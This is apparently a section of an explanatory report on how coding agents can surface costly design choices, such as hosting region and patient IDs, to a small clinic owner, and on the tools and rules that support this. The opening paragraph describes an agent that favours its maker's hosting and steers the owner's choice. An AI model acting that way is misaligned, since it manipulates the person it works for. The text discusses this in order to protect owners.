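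When a coding agent asks the owner to choose, the option it recommends can work like a default. If the agent favors its maker's services, it may recommend its maker's hosting. The owner would then appear to have chosen a host that the agent had effectively already chosen.

Asking about needs, such as which country the records must stay in, reduces this problem because such questions don't favour any company. When the owner must choose between companies, the agent can list them in random order and give the same facts about each, including the price and how to get the data out. Giving no recommendation would probably hurt the clinic owner, who doesn't know enough to compare hosts. A recommendation with a reason, such as "cheapest of the three that store data in your country", at least gives the owner a claim to check.

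Toolmakers could test for steering by showing the same options to many users in different orders. If users usually pick the first host listed, whichever company it is, their choices are weak evidence of what they want.

### Ways to flag a choice, and who pays for them

A question is only one way to protect the owner. Some of the alternatives require no answer at all.

| Method | Example for the clinic | Who bears the cost |
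|---|---|---|
| Question beforehand | "Must patient records stay in one country?" | The owner, who has to stop and answer |
| List of assumptions afterwards | "The database is in the US, and patient numbers start at 1" | The owner, who has to read it before launch |
| Decision record | A file that gives the region, the reason and the rejected options | The agent that writes it and whoever keeps it up to date |
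| Rule in an instruction file | "Store patient data only in this country" | Whoever writes and maintains the rule |
| Safer platform default | New tables show nothing until someone writes access rules | The platform company, and customers who need a different setting |
| Design that keeps an exit open | A second, random ID for each patient | Whoever pays for the extra building work |

Asking the owner before making a choice has the best evidence of any method that involves the owner. Agents solved far more of the incomplete tasks in *SWE-Clar* after asking questions, although those questions were about what the software should do, not what would be hard to change.

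A list of assumptions doesn't interrupt the work, but it only works if the owner reads it in time. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people who found a mistake at the end of an agent's work usually reviewed its history from the beginning. A list of the three or four hardest choices, each with a deadline such as "before the first patient registers", would spare the owner that search. No study cited here has tested such a list for design choices.

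A decision record mainly helps the people and agents who work on the program later. *Context Matters* (2026) notes that such records preserve the reasons for a choice, and that each decision in a program's design depends on earlier ones. A later agent that reads "numeric IDs, chosen for simplicity" would know that nobody had a strong reason for them. But the record doesn't make the IDs easier to replace, and it doesn't inform an owner who never opens it.

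It is better to record a choice when making it than to reconstruct it later. Karan et al. (2026), in *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, asked four models to describe design decisions from saved code changes, and separately assessed whether each description explained why the change was made. The clinic's code can show that it uses numeric IDs but may not show why.

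There is strong evidence that agents obey rules in instruction files. Zhu and colleagues found that when a rule conflicted with the existing code, agents almost always followed the rule. The owner writes the rule once and answers no further questions. But *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* points out that a rule helps only if it is right. The paper also cites a study in which adding structural requirements to tasks lowered the share of tests agents passed by an average of 27 percentage points, so a long list of rules can make agents perform worse.

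People may also be poor at writing rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agents' actions. Participants' own rules stopped fewer unwanted actions than having them decide whether to approve each action or leaving the review to a model. A clinic owner is even less likely to think of a rule about database regions. A medical association could write one file for all its members, with help from someone who knows the law.

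A safer platform default protects even owners who read nothing. If Supabase hid every new table until someone wrote access rules, the extra work would fall on its support staff and on developers who wanted a public table. The hosting region can't have a safer default, because no single country suits every customer. Requiring customers to choose a region isn't enough either, since an agent can fill in the field without telling the owner.

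A design that keeps an exit open also avoids relying on the owner's attention. If the extra building work costs *b* and removes nearly all the later cost, it pays when:

*p* × *L* > *b*

*q* drops out here because nobody has to answer a question. In the earlier example, replacing the numeric IDs after a year would take 46 hours even with an agent's help. If adding a random ID on the first day takes 10 minutes, adding it saves time on average if the chance of needing the change is above about 0.4%, so the agent should add it. Most exits take longer to add, so the agent should do the same calculation first.

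### Building the checks into the tools

Konrad and colleagues propose that tools show an impact statement before the agent writes any code. Their example is a warning that asking for replies in a fixed format adds about 330 lines of code and two new ways to fail. They also suggest thresholds that trigger a review when a program grows unusually fast.

Both ideas would help with a request that adds a lot of code, like the third chatbot in their exercise. Neither would catch the choice of patient IDs, which adds almost no code. For choices like that, an impact statement would need a line about the future, such as "easy to change until the first link goes out". The proposals are untested, and Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that most of the tools for them don't exist yet.

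They arrange the wider set of checks in three layers. The first, constraints, sets what the agent may and may not do, mostly through instruction files. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* similarly advises companies to have their security teams write short, testable rules, such as a requirement to encrypt stored files, and to have every agent load them when it starts work. AWS calls such a file "a strong default" and warns that it doesn't guarantee compliance. OWASP adds that the file needs protection, because anyone who can edit it can influence all the code that follows. It advises against letting an agent change its own rules without approval.

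The second layer, conformance, checks whether the code follows the rules. One of Konrad and colleagues' examples is a rule against adding a database without review, which a program could enforce by comparing the list of dependencies before and after each change. AWS and OWASP recommend a list of approved packages. AWS suggests connecting the agent to a private collection of only those packages, so it can't install anything else by that route. These checks interrupt someone only when an agent tries to go outside the list. But somebody has to maintain the list, and a package that is safe to install can still be hard to replace.

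The third layer, knowledge, gives the agent the project's history. Konrad and colleagues suggest extracting decisions from the agent's written reasoning and saving them as decision records. This could work well for the choice of a database if the agent compared it with two others. It would miss the choice of numeric IDs if the agent used them without considering alternatives, so a tool would also have to look for choices in the finished code.

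AWS recommends that a person review a written specification before the agent starts, and focus on that document instead of reading every line of code. The specification is a natural place to ask where patient records must stay. AWS also advises against sending every change to a person, because reviewers then approve by reflex. OWASP wants a named person to be responsible for each change an agent makes. In the clinic, that would be the owner, who can approve a change but can't assess it.

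Both sets of guidance concern security more than design, and neither reports a test of whether its advice prevents costly changes later. AWS also sells several of the tools it recommends. Most of the advice assumes a company has a security team, a review process and someone to maintain the rules. The clinic has none of these. Its owner can answer a few questions, but the rest of its protection has to come from the agent or the platform.
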